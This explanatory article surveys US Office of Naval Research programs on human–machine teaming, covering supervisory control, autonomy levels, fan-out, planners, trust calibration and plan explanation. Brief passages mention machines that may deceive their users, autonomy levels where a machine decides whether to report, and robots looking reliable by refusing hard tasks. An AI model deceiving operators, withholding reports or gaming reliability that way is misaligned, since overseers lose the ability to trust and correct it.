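# US Office of Naval Research programs on human–machine teaming, trust and transparency

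## The Office of Naval Research and what it funds

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds scientific research for the US Navy and Marine Corps. Congress created it in 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" to support naval power and national security, words repeated in its current *Science & Technology Strategy* (Office of Naval Research, 2026). Universities and companies do much of the work. ONR also has its own laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, and owns ocean research ships that American universities operate, according to The Maritime Executive's *DOGE Staffer Takes Helm at Office of Naval Research* (2025). Its budget is more than $2 billion a year, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy replaces admiral leading naval research with former DOGE staffer* (2025).

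Some of this research is about people who work with autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose some of their own actions within a task that people set. ONR was funding such work by the 1970s, including a 1978 MIT report on how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. The work matters to the Navy because its crews are small, its vehicles may stay out for a long time, and radio and acoustic links at sea are slow and often drop out. An operator who cannot watch a vehicle has to decide in advance how much to let it do on its own.

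### The basic terms

Supervisory control is the oldest idea in this field. A person sets goals and monitors while a computer handles the details, as when a ship's officer gives an autopilot a course and then watches the compass. In human–machine teaming, which is looser and more ambitious, people and machines divide a task and each adjusts to what the other does.

Trust is a person's expectation that a machine will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the machine's output or overriding it. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. For example, a driver in a strange city who has hit two dead ends that morning while following a navigation app may no longer trust it but still follow it for lack of a map. Back home a week later, the same driver may believe the app's route is the fastest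 but ignore it because the coast road is prettier. Judging the driver's trust only by the turns taken would give the wrong answer both times.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the machine performs in the current conditions. A driver with calibrated trust believes a navigation app on the highway but doubts it in a housing development built last month. Transparency is how well a person can see what a machine is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. An explanation is narrower, a message that gives reasons for one decision or plan. An app that shows the whole route and its traffic is fairly transparent even if it never gives a reason for a turn.

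### How money reaches a researcher

Defense agencies grade a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale of Technology Readiness Levels. ONR funds work from level 1, the observation of basic principles, up to level 6 or 7, the demonstration of a prototype in realistic conditions. The uncrewed ship Seahawk, which ONR delivered to the fleet in 2026, is near the top of that range, while most research on trust and teaming is near the bottom.

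Program officers are the most important people to an applicant. These ONR staff each manage a portfolio in some field, choose projects for it and keep in touch with the researchers afterward. They usually seek projects through a standing call for proposals. The Office of Naval Research's *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* (2024) invites proposals from universities, companies and other researchers worldwide, in almost any branch of science or engineering, with no set minimum or maximum award. Navy and other government laboratories cannot apply through it and have to approach ONR directly. Applicants first send a white paper, a short outline of the idea, and then a full proposal. Successful applicants receive a grant, a contract or a cooperative agreement.

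The announcement is so broad that it gives applicants little idea of what ONR will fund. They can find that on the program pages, which list the problems each officer wants solved. The announcement closes on December 31, 2026, and as of late 2026 ONR's *Current Funding Opportunities* page listed no successor.

ONR often funds larger university projects through a separate competition, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which it runs jointly with the Army and Air Force research offices. MURI began in 1985 and funds teams from several disciplines to do high-risk basic research on topics the three offices choose. The Department of Defense's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* announcement for fiscal year 2026 offered up to $1.5 million a year for a typical grant and about $170 million over five years across all three services.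 Only US universities can receive the money, though companies and defense laboratories may collaborate without MURI funding. The process is slow, with white papers due in May 2025, full proposals due in September, and grants planned to start in May 2026. ONR proposed nine of the 22 topics, including the evaluation and monitoring of large generative AI systems. The Department of Defense credits much of MURI's success to program officers who closely manage the projects and guide the research.

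One such grant funded an MIT-led project on human–robot rescue teams. The MIT Media Lab names the sponsor as an ONR MURI award titled "Cognitively Compatible and Balanced Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Military Domains", with partners at Stanford, Vanderbilt, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Washington. The team started from the "fan-out" problem. Each extra remote vehicle takes up some of its supervisor's attention and some of the communication link, which limits how many vehicles one person can handle. Better displays might raise that limit a little, but the team wanted robots to work as peers of the humans, either beside them or at a distance, and to behave in ways that suit human limits of thought and communication.

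The test scenario was an urban emergency involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive hazards. A few human responders would work with many more ground and aerial robots on search, retrieval and rescue. The robots would also have to interact with victims who had no training with robots.

### The programs

Science of Autonomy is the broadest of the ONR programs that bear on this subject. Marc Steinberg has been its program officer since ONR created it in 2009, according to the biography in Penn State's *Science of Autonomy* seminar notice. The program funds methods rather than vehicles, sensors or radios. ONR's *Science of Autonomy* page lists naval conditions that these methods should suit, including sparse communications, users with very different levels of skill, and "the need for automation to explain its capabilities to the user". On the same page, ONR asks for new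 ways to divide roles between people and machines, two-way communication between them, and scientific models of how they interact. A second, more applied part of the program takes ideas that have worked on paper or in simple laboratory experiments and examines whether they work at the scale and in the disordered conditions of naval operations.

Thomas McKenna manages the other two main programs. The first concerns physical robots. The Office of Naval Research's *Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems* page calls for affordable humanoid robots that can help with maintenance, inspection and firefighting aboard ship, and for agile robots that can join a squad in dangerous urban operations. People should be able to train these robots by demonstration and spoken instruction, talk to them in ordinary language, and negotiate with them over who does what. ONR's aims still include the older idea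 of supervisory control, alongside the newer one of "peer-to-peer collaboration".

Through McKenna's second program, *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming*, ONR seeks models of human cognition and computer architectures that reach human-level intelligence. The aim is to build systems that "enhance or replace humans" and also excel as teammates, trainers and assistants. Many of the program's goals concern the machine's understanding of people. ONR wants machines to anticipate when an operator is overloaded and to acquire a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend and so predict what they will do.

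The programs differ in who needs to understand whom. Steinberg's page includes the user's need to learn what the machine can do. McKenna's cognitive science page also uses the word "explanations", but for the machine's account of why *people* act as they do. A system could become very good at explaining people and still be opaque to the sailor next to it. The words "enhance" and "replace" also describe different problems. An operator using a decision aid can check its advice one case at a time. If a machine replaces the operator, whoever sends it out must judge it, perhaps hours before it acts. One robot may do both, since a humanoid on a fire hose replaces one sailor and takes orders from another.

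Unlike these three pages, the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Cybernetics* page mentions trust by name. It describes a program for small, cheap, expendable uncrewed vehicles, and lists "trust and deception between unmanned systems and humans" and the question of when each side can trust or deceive the other. ONR does not specify whether the human is an enemy or the machine's own operator. This matters because an operator can hardly calibrate trust in a machine that may be built to mislead its user.

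### The position in late 2026

ONR's current strategy, published in July 2026, divides its work into 11 focus areas and 63 research areas. Human Machine Teaming is a research area under Human and Biological Systems, while machine learning, collaborative agents and the control of autonomous systems come under Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. No research area has trust, transparency or explanation in its name. Work on these topics could still be funded under teaming or under the area for testing and verification, but trust will not be a separate research area when ONR draws up the 15-year plans it has promised for each focus area.

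Under the strategy, ONR uses an "Only ONR" test to score problems on two scales. One runs from incremental improvement to transformation, and the other from technology with a large outside market to technology that only the Navy and Marine Corps would buy. ONR wants the problems that score high on both, and it will drop projects that do not fit. It applies the test loosely to basic research, which rarely attracts commercial money, and more strictly as work gets closer to a product.

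The case for ONR funding human–machine research depends on the topic. Technology companies already spend heavily on AI assistants, so a general study of how people respond to a chatbot's explanations would probably look like something the market will supply. The case is much stronger for a study of how a watch officer should judge an underwater vehicle that reports twice a day. ONR also proposes to measure success by fielded capabilities that give sailors and Marines an advantage, whereas a prototype used to be enough. Research on trust often produces findings or design advice, and it is not obvious how to count these.

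ONR also plans to use more AI in its own work. DefenseScoop's *ONR launching 'research by AI' initiative* (2026) describes plans for AI that conducts basic and applied research, and for AI assistants for program officers. In the strategy, ONR acknowledges that checking AI-generated results by human review or experiment would bring back the human bottleneck. It will therefore also explore having independent AI systems check the results, under a human oversight framework that it has yet to develop. Program officers will have to decide how far to rely on AI assessments of a research field, a question close to the one studied in the trust research they fund.

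In October 2025 Rachel Riley replaced Rear Admiral Kurt Rothenhaus, who has a doctorate in software engineering, as head of ONR. Riley is a former McKinsey partner who had worked on staff cuts at the health department for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The Maritime Executive found no engineering or research experience on Riley's public résumé, apart from the months at the health department. In February 2026 the Navy began a review of its whole organization that could reshape its civilian workforce (Obis, 2026, *Navy launches departmentwide organizational review that could reshape civilian workforce*). None of ONR's *News Releases* up to November 5, 2026 announces a change to the human–machine programs, and Steinberg and McKenna remain the named contacts.

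Funding is the larger uncertainty. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists what the administration requested in April (the department was called the Department of Defense until 2025). ONR does not control all the money in these budget lines, and none of them shows human–machine research separately.

| Navy research line ($ millions) | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
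|---|---|---|---|
| University Research Initiatives | 113.2 | 68.9 | no figure |
| Defense Research Sciences | 487.2 | 535.6 | 525.4 |
| Applied research, all lines | 1,138.8 | 1,415.2 | 935.3 |
| Advanced technology development, all lines | 1,073.9 | 1,574.9 | 1,062.4 |

Applied research would fall by about a third in one year, to well below its 2025 level. Advanced technology development would fall by a similar share, to roughly its 2025 level. Basic research, the sum of the first two lines, would fall by 13 percent, nearly all of it because University Research Initiatives, the budget heading that includes MURI, would disappear. The Department of War gives no reason in the exhibit, and the other basic research line does not rise to make up the difference.

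ONR nonetheless published a call for fiscal year 2027 MURI proposals on September 21, 2026, with white papers due on November 20 and full proposals due the following April. MURI grants depend on congressional appropriations, which can differ from what the administration requests. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion more for defense as a whole than the administration's discretionary request.

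## Supervising machines, sharing control and working in teams

ONR's programs cover three ways of dividing work between people and machines. These differ mostly in who may change the plan. Under supervisory control, only the person may change it. Under mixed-initiative control, the machine may also propose or start a change. In a team, each side must also track what the other is doing. Real systems blend the three, so an operator may leave the steering to a vehicle, share route planning with software, and still have to coordinate with both.

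### Control over a slow link

In 1977 and 1978 ONR paid MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory to study undersea teleoperators, which are remotely controlled vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were near their safe depth limit, and nobody could yet build a robot that did one-off jobs underwater by itself. A person therefore had to control the vehicle from a distance, using sound if it had no cable. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), written under ONR contract N00014-77-C-0256, reviewed the problem from the tasks and hardware to theories of how a person supervises a partly automatic machine.

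Sound is a poor way to steer an undersea vehicle because of the delay, which Verplank calculated in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, a study partly funded by the same contract. A signal takes about a second to reach a vehicle 5,000 feet away and another second to come back. A coarse television picture of 80,000 bits, sent at 10,000 bits a second, adds eight seconds. The picture is therefore ten seconds old by the time the operator's first reaction to it reaches the vehicle. The lag grows to as much as 18 seconds just before the next picture arrives.

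Verplank built a simulator in which an operator with a joystick followed two straight ridges across rough ground, with a new picture every eight seconds. The operator could keep track of a ridge only at extremely slow speed, and a single ridge, half the course, then took about five minutes and 40 pictures. Verplank next added a symbol that moved at once with the joystick and showed the vehicle's current position as estimated by a model of its motion. With the symbol, the whole course took three minutes and 23 pictures. The result was preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, because the simulated sea had no currents and Verplank tried only one set of delays.

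A display like this helps a person steer despite the delay. Supervisory control relieves them of most of the steering. A computer on the vehicle holds the depth and heading, corrects small errors at once, and needs only an occasional instruction from the operator above.

The same laboratory was developing a system of this kind for mechanical arms, called SUPERMAN. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm's hand on the nut, then entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the program let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise the nut was free and the program stopped. The operator taught the arm the routine once and could then start it with one button, or take back control by pulling on the control stick.

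### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank also set out a scale of how much of a decision the computer takes over. Later researchers have borrowed and reworded it many times.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps work out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Also suggests one option | May ignore the suggestion |
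| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Has time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterward | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Hears what the computer chooses to send |
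| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Has no fixed part |

Up to level 5, nothing happens until the person acts. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 upward, the person cannot object in time, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about the machine's action.

Suppose a vehicle is surveying a seabed cable and its sonar detects a fishing net across the route. At level 3, the vehicle sends the operator two detours, one inshore and one offshore, recommends the offshore one, and uses up battery while it waits for the operator to choose. At level 6, it tells the operator that it will go offshore in five minutes, and an operator who knows that trawlers are working there can veto the detour. At level 8, it takes the detour and finishes the survey, and the operator, who sees a completed mission, may never ask about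 the 300 meters of cable that the sonar missed.

The communication link matters as much as the level of automation. At level 6, the operator nominally has five minutes to veto the vehicle's move offshore, but if the warning doesn't arrive, the time runs out and the vehicle goes anyway.

### The case against a single scale

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), argue that the idea of levels of autonomy misleads designers. They point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can manage without help, or self-directedness, which is what people allow it to do without permission. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their controllers allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite case, a machine with more freedom than ability, is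 more dangerous. A single number cannot describe both properties, and it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar view in its 2012 report on autonomy. In the passages that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the board recommends that the Pentagon stop debating levels of autonomy. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and each can have its own division of labor, which may change from minute to minute. The board partly blamed readers of the scale for turning a description of how people and computers share a decision into a series of development milestones.

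By then, Sheridan had dealt with half of this objection. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens grade four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Two survey vehicles might both leave the choice of detour to the operator, but one identifies the net itself while the other sends raw sonar images in which the operator has to spot it. Both could be at level 3 on the old scale. Under the newer model, they get the same low grade for choosing an action but very different grades for analysis, where the second operator is likely to go wrong.

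The other half of the objection is about how people and machines depend on each other, and replacing one grade with four does not address it. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating part of a job also creates new work, because someone has to coordinate with the automated part. The vehicle that identifies nets by itself saves its operator from staring at sonar images, but the operator now needs a way to know when it has mistaken a rock for a net. Grades do not show a designer how to provide this, whatever the scale.

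The scale is still useful for asking who can stop the machine and when, but it is a poor measure of progress, though planners found it attractive. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011) presented a Defense Department plan with a diagram of rising autonomy, from machines that only react to machines that reason. Junker was an ONR division director who led the department's council on autonomy research. The brief gives zero as the best number of people supporting a machine.

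### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Junker also wanted no more than one operator for a whole team of uncrewed vehicles. Whether one person can manage that depends on how long each vehicle can look after itself. Researchers at Brigham Young University turned this into an estimate of fan-out, the limit that the MIT-led rescue-robot project hoped to escape by making robots into peers. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably with no attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Then:

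fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a vehicle can run unattended for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, one operator can handle six vehicles, attending to the other five while the first runs and returning just as it needs help again.

This assumes that the operator is never late. In practice a vehicle may sit idle because the operator is busy with another one, or has not noticed that it needs help. Researchers at MIT corrected the estimate by adding this waiting time to the interaction time:

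fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 40 seconds of waiting raises the time each vehicle takes up in the cycle from 60 to 100 seconds and reduces the number of vehicles one operator can supervise from 6 to 4.

This estimate is still too high if the waiting time was measured in a test with few vehicles. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. A simulation that included this effect matched the experimental data better and made better predictions for other mixes of vehicles. Each added vehicle therefore makes the others wait longer. If waiting in the example rose to 90 seconds, the estimate would drop to 3.

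The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and their needs as evenly spaced, although a storm or an attack could make all of them need help at once. It has no term for the time an operator takes to remember what a vehicle was doing. It gives the number of vehicles a person can keep running, which may be more than the number that does the mission best. Neglect time depends on how far a vehicle's performance may fall before someone calls it unacceptable. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, treat team size as one of several linked questions, along with how much autonomy the robots should have and when that should change.

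The largest limitation may be that the operator attends to each vehicle separately. If the vehicles divide the work among themselves, the operator can give goals to the whole group, as when one operator supervised several boats at sea in an ONR demonstration. But then the operator has to deal with the software that divides the work.

### Sharing the initiative with a planner

ONR was funding mixed-initiative control under that name by 1980. *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) describes a command language for underwater mechanical arms that let control pass between the operator and the computer. In four years of laboratory work, operators were faster and made fewer mistakes when they steered the arm's hand directly and the computer worked out each joint's angle. Automatic movement to a chosen point brought no immediate gain. Longer automatic sequences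 helped when the task broke into separate steps with simple movements, or when the operator could not see well. Chu and colleagues also warned that computer aid could be worse than manual control if communication between person and machine was awkward.

Thirty years later the same problem came up with whole groups of vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe an ONR-funded planner for aircraft and other vehicles that search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The operator chooses which tasks go in the plan, classifies the targets and must approve every weapon launch. The software assigns the tasks to vehicles and plans their routes.

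The vehicles divide tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would improve the score of its plan and bids that amount. The vehicles exchange bids with their neighbors, give each task to the highest bidder, and repeat until no two vehicles hold the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second. The auction continues if the link to the operator fails.

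The vehicles search using a map divided into cells, each assigned a probability of holding an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the software multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − *f*. A cell with a 40 percent chance of holding a target falls to 20 percent after a vehicle has observed half of it. The software picks the path with the highest total chance of finding something. It plans only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows so quickly with the length of the path. A vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby cells and miss a distant area more likely to hold a target.

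An operator can direct where the system goes. In an experiment, human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent. The guidance made no significant difference on tasks that needed fast, exact calculation, which is roughly what we would expect from the division of labor between operator and system.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) used the same system to test how often the planner should prompt operators for a decision. ONR and Aurora Flight Sciences sponsored the work. The planner could produce a new schedule within seconds, but it notified operators only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and only if it rated the new schedule better than the current one. A button then lit up green and a tone sounded. Operators could accept, reject or try to change the schedule, and could ask for a new one at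 any time.

Frequent replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered the whole system's performance. Operators who considered new plans when the planner prompted them performed better, with a lower workload, than those who ignored the prompts and replanned on their own schedule. At least a third of operators ignored the prompts. About 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating, and some complained that its priorities did not match theirs.

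Operators who cooperated with the planner did well in the experiment, but this does not show that reluctant operators would improve if told to cooperate. The operators chose for themselves whether to follow the planner's prompts. Those with video game experience tended to cooperate more, and they may have been better at the task for other reasons.

In another ONR-funded study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators control how often prompts appeared. The 29 participants, about a third of whom had some military experience, each ran three 15-minute missions that started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could turn a dial to any interval from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

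Workload had differed between the three rates when they were fixed, but it no longer did when operators could adjust them, so the dial seems to have helped people pace themselves. It did not raise performance overall. Operators who started at 30 seconds still found the fewest targets, and those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the highest number of hostile targets. People also tended to choose settings close to the one they started with, so a designer's choice of default interval still influences the result even when operators can change it.

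Neither experiment did much to address the complaint about priorities. Planners of this kind consider only the factors their designers chose and give each a fixed weight. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues later let operators change the planner's priorities during a mission. Another experiment tried to change how much operators trusted the same planner.

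### Software as a teammate

Even when an operator can accept, reject or reset a planner, the planner has no model of what the operator is trying to do. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, argue that teamwork requires more than moving tasks back and forth. Each member must be able to see what the others are doing, predict what they will do next and redirect them when necessary. The article compares automated help to a five-year-old helping with the dishes. The adult washes less but has to watch the child, and may not save any effort.

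Bradshaw and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students worked with software agents to move blocks. Giving the agents more autonomy did not always help the team. Sometimes the agents became harder to follow and coordination broke down more often.

McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers tested a software teammate in a more demanding job in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018). Three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer set the camera. They communicated by text chat. In ten teams the pilot was a computer model of human thinking, in another ten it was an ordinary participant who was new to the task, and in the last ten it was an experimenter who played an expert and was careful to send and request information at the right moments.

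Crews with the expert pilot performed best. Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice human, but they were less efficient at processing each target. The software could fly the aircraft and answer messages, but it rarely sent its teammates information before they asked for it. A photographer needs the altitude and speed early enough to set the camera, and having to ask for them wastes time at every target.

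The software and novice crews scored similarly, but with ten teams per condition, this is weak evidence that the two kinds of pilot are equally good. The expert's success does not prove that well-timed messages made the difference, since the expert also knew the task better. The 2018 software also struggled with loosely worded messages, so its human teammates had to write carefully. Language models have largely removed that problem, but even if they answer questions well, they can still leave a photographer waiting if they do not recognize when a teammate needs to know something.

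## Trust, transparency and explanation

A message from a machine is useful only if the operator believes it when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. Trust researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which in some conditions means that operators should trust the machine less.

### A detector in clear and murky water

Suppose an underwater vehicle photographs objects on the seabed and labels each one a mine or a rock. The labels are right 90 percent of the time in clear water and 60 percent in murky water. In both conditions, an operator accepts 95 percent of the labels and rejects the rest more or less at random, treating a rejected "mine" as a rock and a rejected "rock" as a mine.

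| Out of 200 labels | Clear water | Murky water |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 171 | 114 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 19 | 76 |
| Right labels rejected | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 1 | 4 |

Accepting almost every label works well in clear water, but in murky water it lets through four times as many wrong ones, and more trust would let through a few more.

Trusting the detector less overall does not solve the problem either. An operator who accepted a random 60 percent of the murky-water labels, to match the detector's accuracy, would make only 104 correct decisions out of 200, compared with 120 from accepting every label. The operator needs to know which labels are doubtful, or to send the vehicle back for a closer look whenever the water is murky.

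A display that gave the detector's average accuracy would mislead. If the vehicle spent equal time in both kinds of water, the average would be 75 percent, which would understate the detector's accuracy in one and greatly overstate it in the other. A better display would show the current visibility, the detector's record in that visibility, and the photograph itself.

A confidence figure beside each label helps if low figures go with wrong labels, but misleads if the detector reports 95 percent confidence when it mislabels a blurred rock. Evidence on whether confidence information helps is mixed. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved both calibration and team performance. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency helped people use automated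 advice more accurately, but confidence information did not.

### Whose trust

ONR's stated goal is for people to rely on a machine as much as is appropriate for that machine. In the briefing *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Stack (2019), then ONR's portfolio manager for autonomy, called for systems that people in combat can "appropriately rely on". Stack distinguished four kinds of trust.

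Individual trust determines whether an operator will use the mine detector, and institutional trust determines whether the Navy will accept and buy it. Coalition trust concerns whether one nation's systems will follow another's rules of engagement. The last kind, a machine's trust in people, matters when an operator has a poor or mistaken picture of the situation. For example, designers must decide in advance what a vehicle should do if an operator with an old chart orders it through a channel where its sonar shows a net.

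Operators and the Navy may differ on whether to trust a system. Operators may like a detector that the Navy refuses to buy, or the Navy may buy one because it did well in clear-water trials, only for crews to soon stop using it. Individual trust is the easiest to study because student volunteers can stand in for operators, whereas a procurement office's decisions are hard to simulate with volunteers.

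### Why questionnaires and behavior disagree

Researchers often measure trust by asking people about it. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire by the psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, separates trust in a machine's competence from moral trust. People rate how well words such as "capable" and "sincere" describe the machine. Competence is what matters for a mine detector, but moral trust becomes relevant when a machine could withhold information or mislead its user, a possibility that ONR raises in its Naval Cybernetics program.

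No questionnaire measures reliance, which depends on the stakes, the time available and how well the operator could do the job by hand, as well as on trust. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an Air Force-funded experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept each answer immediately or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone was right 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right.

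Students who had no information about accuracy gave the faulty drone and the perfect ones similar trust ratings. Others learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer. Their ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately, so the trust ratings alone would have overstated the benefit of the information.

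*Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* (Bhattacharyya and Carroll, 2022) describes a surveillance experiment with four simulated drones. Performance, stress and workload all looked better when the drones classified targets themselves and people only confirmed or vetoed the result, but trust in the drones did not differ significantly.

### Shifting trust before a mission

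In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tried to change how much operators trusted the automated planner from the earlier scheduling experiments. Three groups received different "priming", information meant to influence their trust, before they flew simulated missions. People who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much, and those primed to trust it less achieved 10 percent better system performance than those primed to trust it more.

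Words alone can therefore change trust enough to affect a mission. But lowering trust helped the gamers because their trust had started too high, and the same warning could harm a skeptical operator's performance. Priming also doesn't adjust to changes in a machine's performance. A warning about the mine detector before launch would lower trust even in clear water, where the operator's trust was already about right.

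### Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model

Sometimes an operator doubts a good plan because the operator's model of the situation differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), funded by ONR and NASA, argues that an explanation should correct this difference. Earlier planners mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model, which helps few people other than experts who share that model.

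A planning model, *M*, lists the available actions, what each one requires, changes and costs, the starting situation and the goal. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in that model, and is infinite if the plan fails. *C\**(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works. The robot has a model *M*ᴿ, and the person has an idea of that model, *M*ᴴ. The robot picks a plan π\* that is cheapest in its own model:

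*C*(π\*, *M*ᴿ) = *C\**(*M*ᴿ)

The plan puzzles the person if something cheaper seems available:

*C*(π\*, *M*ᴴ) > *C\**(*M*ᴴ)

An explanation is a set of corrections to *M*ᴴ, all of them true in *M*ᴿ, that produces an updated model *M*′. It is complete if the robot's plan is now the cheapest:

*C*(π\*, *M*′) = *C\**(*M*′)

The planner looks for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

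Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk of toppling sees no reason to tuck and expects only the other three.

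| What the person has learned | Cheapest plan in the person's model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Unworkable |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Tied for best |

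The smallest explanation is the single fact in the second row, but later information can invalidate it. A person who then learns about the torso, but not that tucking lowers it, will think the robot has forgotten a step. The two facts in the last row take longer to convey, but no further fact about the robot can invalidate the explanation they give. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic.

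In two of three standard planning problems, the smallest explanation had to correct only one to three of the ten differences between the models. In the third, a logistics problem, it had to correct four or five out of five. The search for an explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues then tested the method on 27 people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018). Participants judged a rescue robot's routes using a map that might be out of date, and could give up a few points to see corrections to it. Those who did so mostly judged correctly whether the route was the best one, and most participants said their trust in the robot had risen. However, every route in the study was passable, so it could not show whether trust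 would fall, as it should, when a robot proposed a route that did not work.

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but it may then act less efficiently. In the same study, the robot's best routes scored 5.5 on average, where lower is better, and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while routes that already made sense on the person's map scored 16.

Model reconciliation assumes that the planner knows what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as the machine can. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several equally small minimal explanations, and that people do not find them equally valuable.

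The most serious limit for naval use is that the robot's model may be wrong. If an operator knows that trawlers are working offshore but the vehicle's model omits them, a perfect explanation of the offshore route would replace the operator's correct belief with a mistaken one. The 2017 paper allows for the person to argue back but does not work out how. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the person's "why not" questions into new constraints on the plan. The operator could ask why the vehicle is not going inshore and see how an inshore route compares with the planned one.

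### Robots that assess their own ability

An operator who understands a robot's plan still needs to know whether the robot can carry it out. Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018) announced SUCCESS, a five-year, $7.5 million ONR-sponsored MURI project on this question. The other member universities were Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

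*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) sets out the project's framework. Proficiency is how likely a robot is to complete a task, and how much of it the robot is likely to complete, in a given time, under a given range of conditions and to a given standard. A robot can estimate its proficiency before a task to decide whether to accept it, during the task to decide whether to change the plan or ask for help, and afterward to improve later estimates.

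An accurate estimate is useful only if every step of the exchange that follows also succeeds. In an example from the paper, a robot calculates that it will probably drop a bin of screws and warns a person. The person hears the warning but does not understand the reason for it, so they ask. The robot must then recognize the question and give more detail.

Norton and colleagues collect measures for each step, though experiments have not yet validated some of them. One is a plot of a robot's accuracy on the tasks it accepts against the share it refuses, since a robot can appear very reliable by refusing every difficult task. Another is the time between a robot's prediction of a failure and the failure. Ten minutes' warning may be enough in a workshop, but it doesn't help the operator of a vehicle that reports twice a day.

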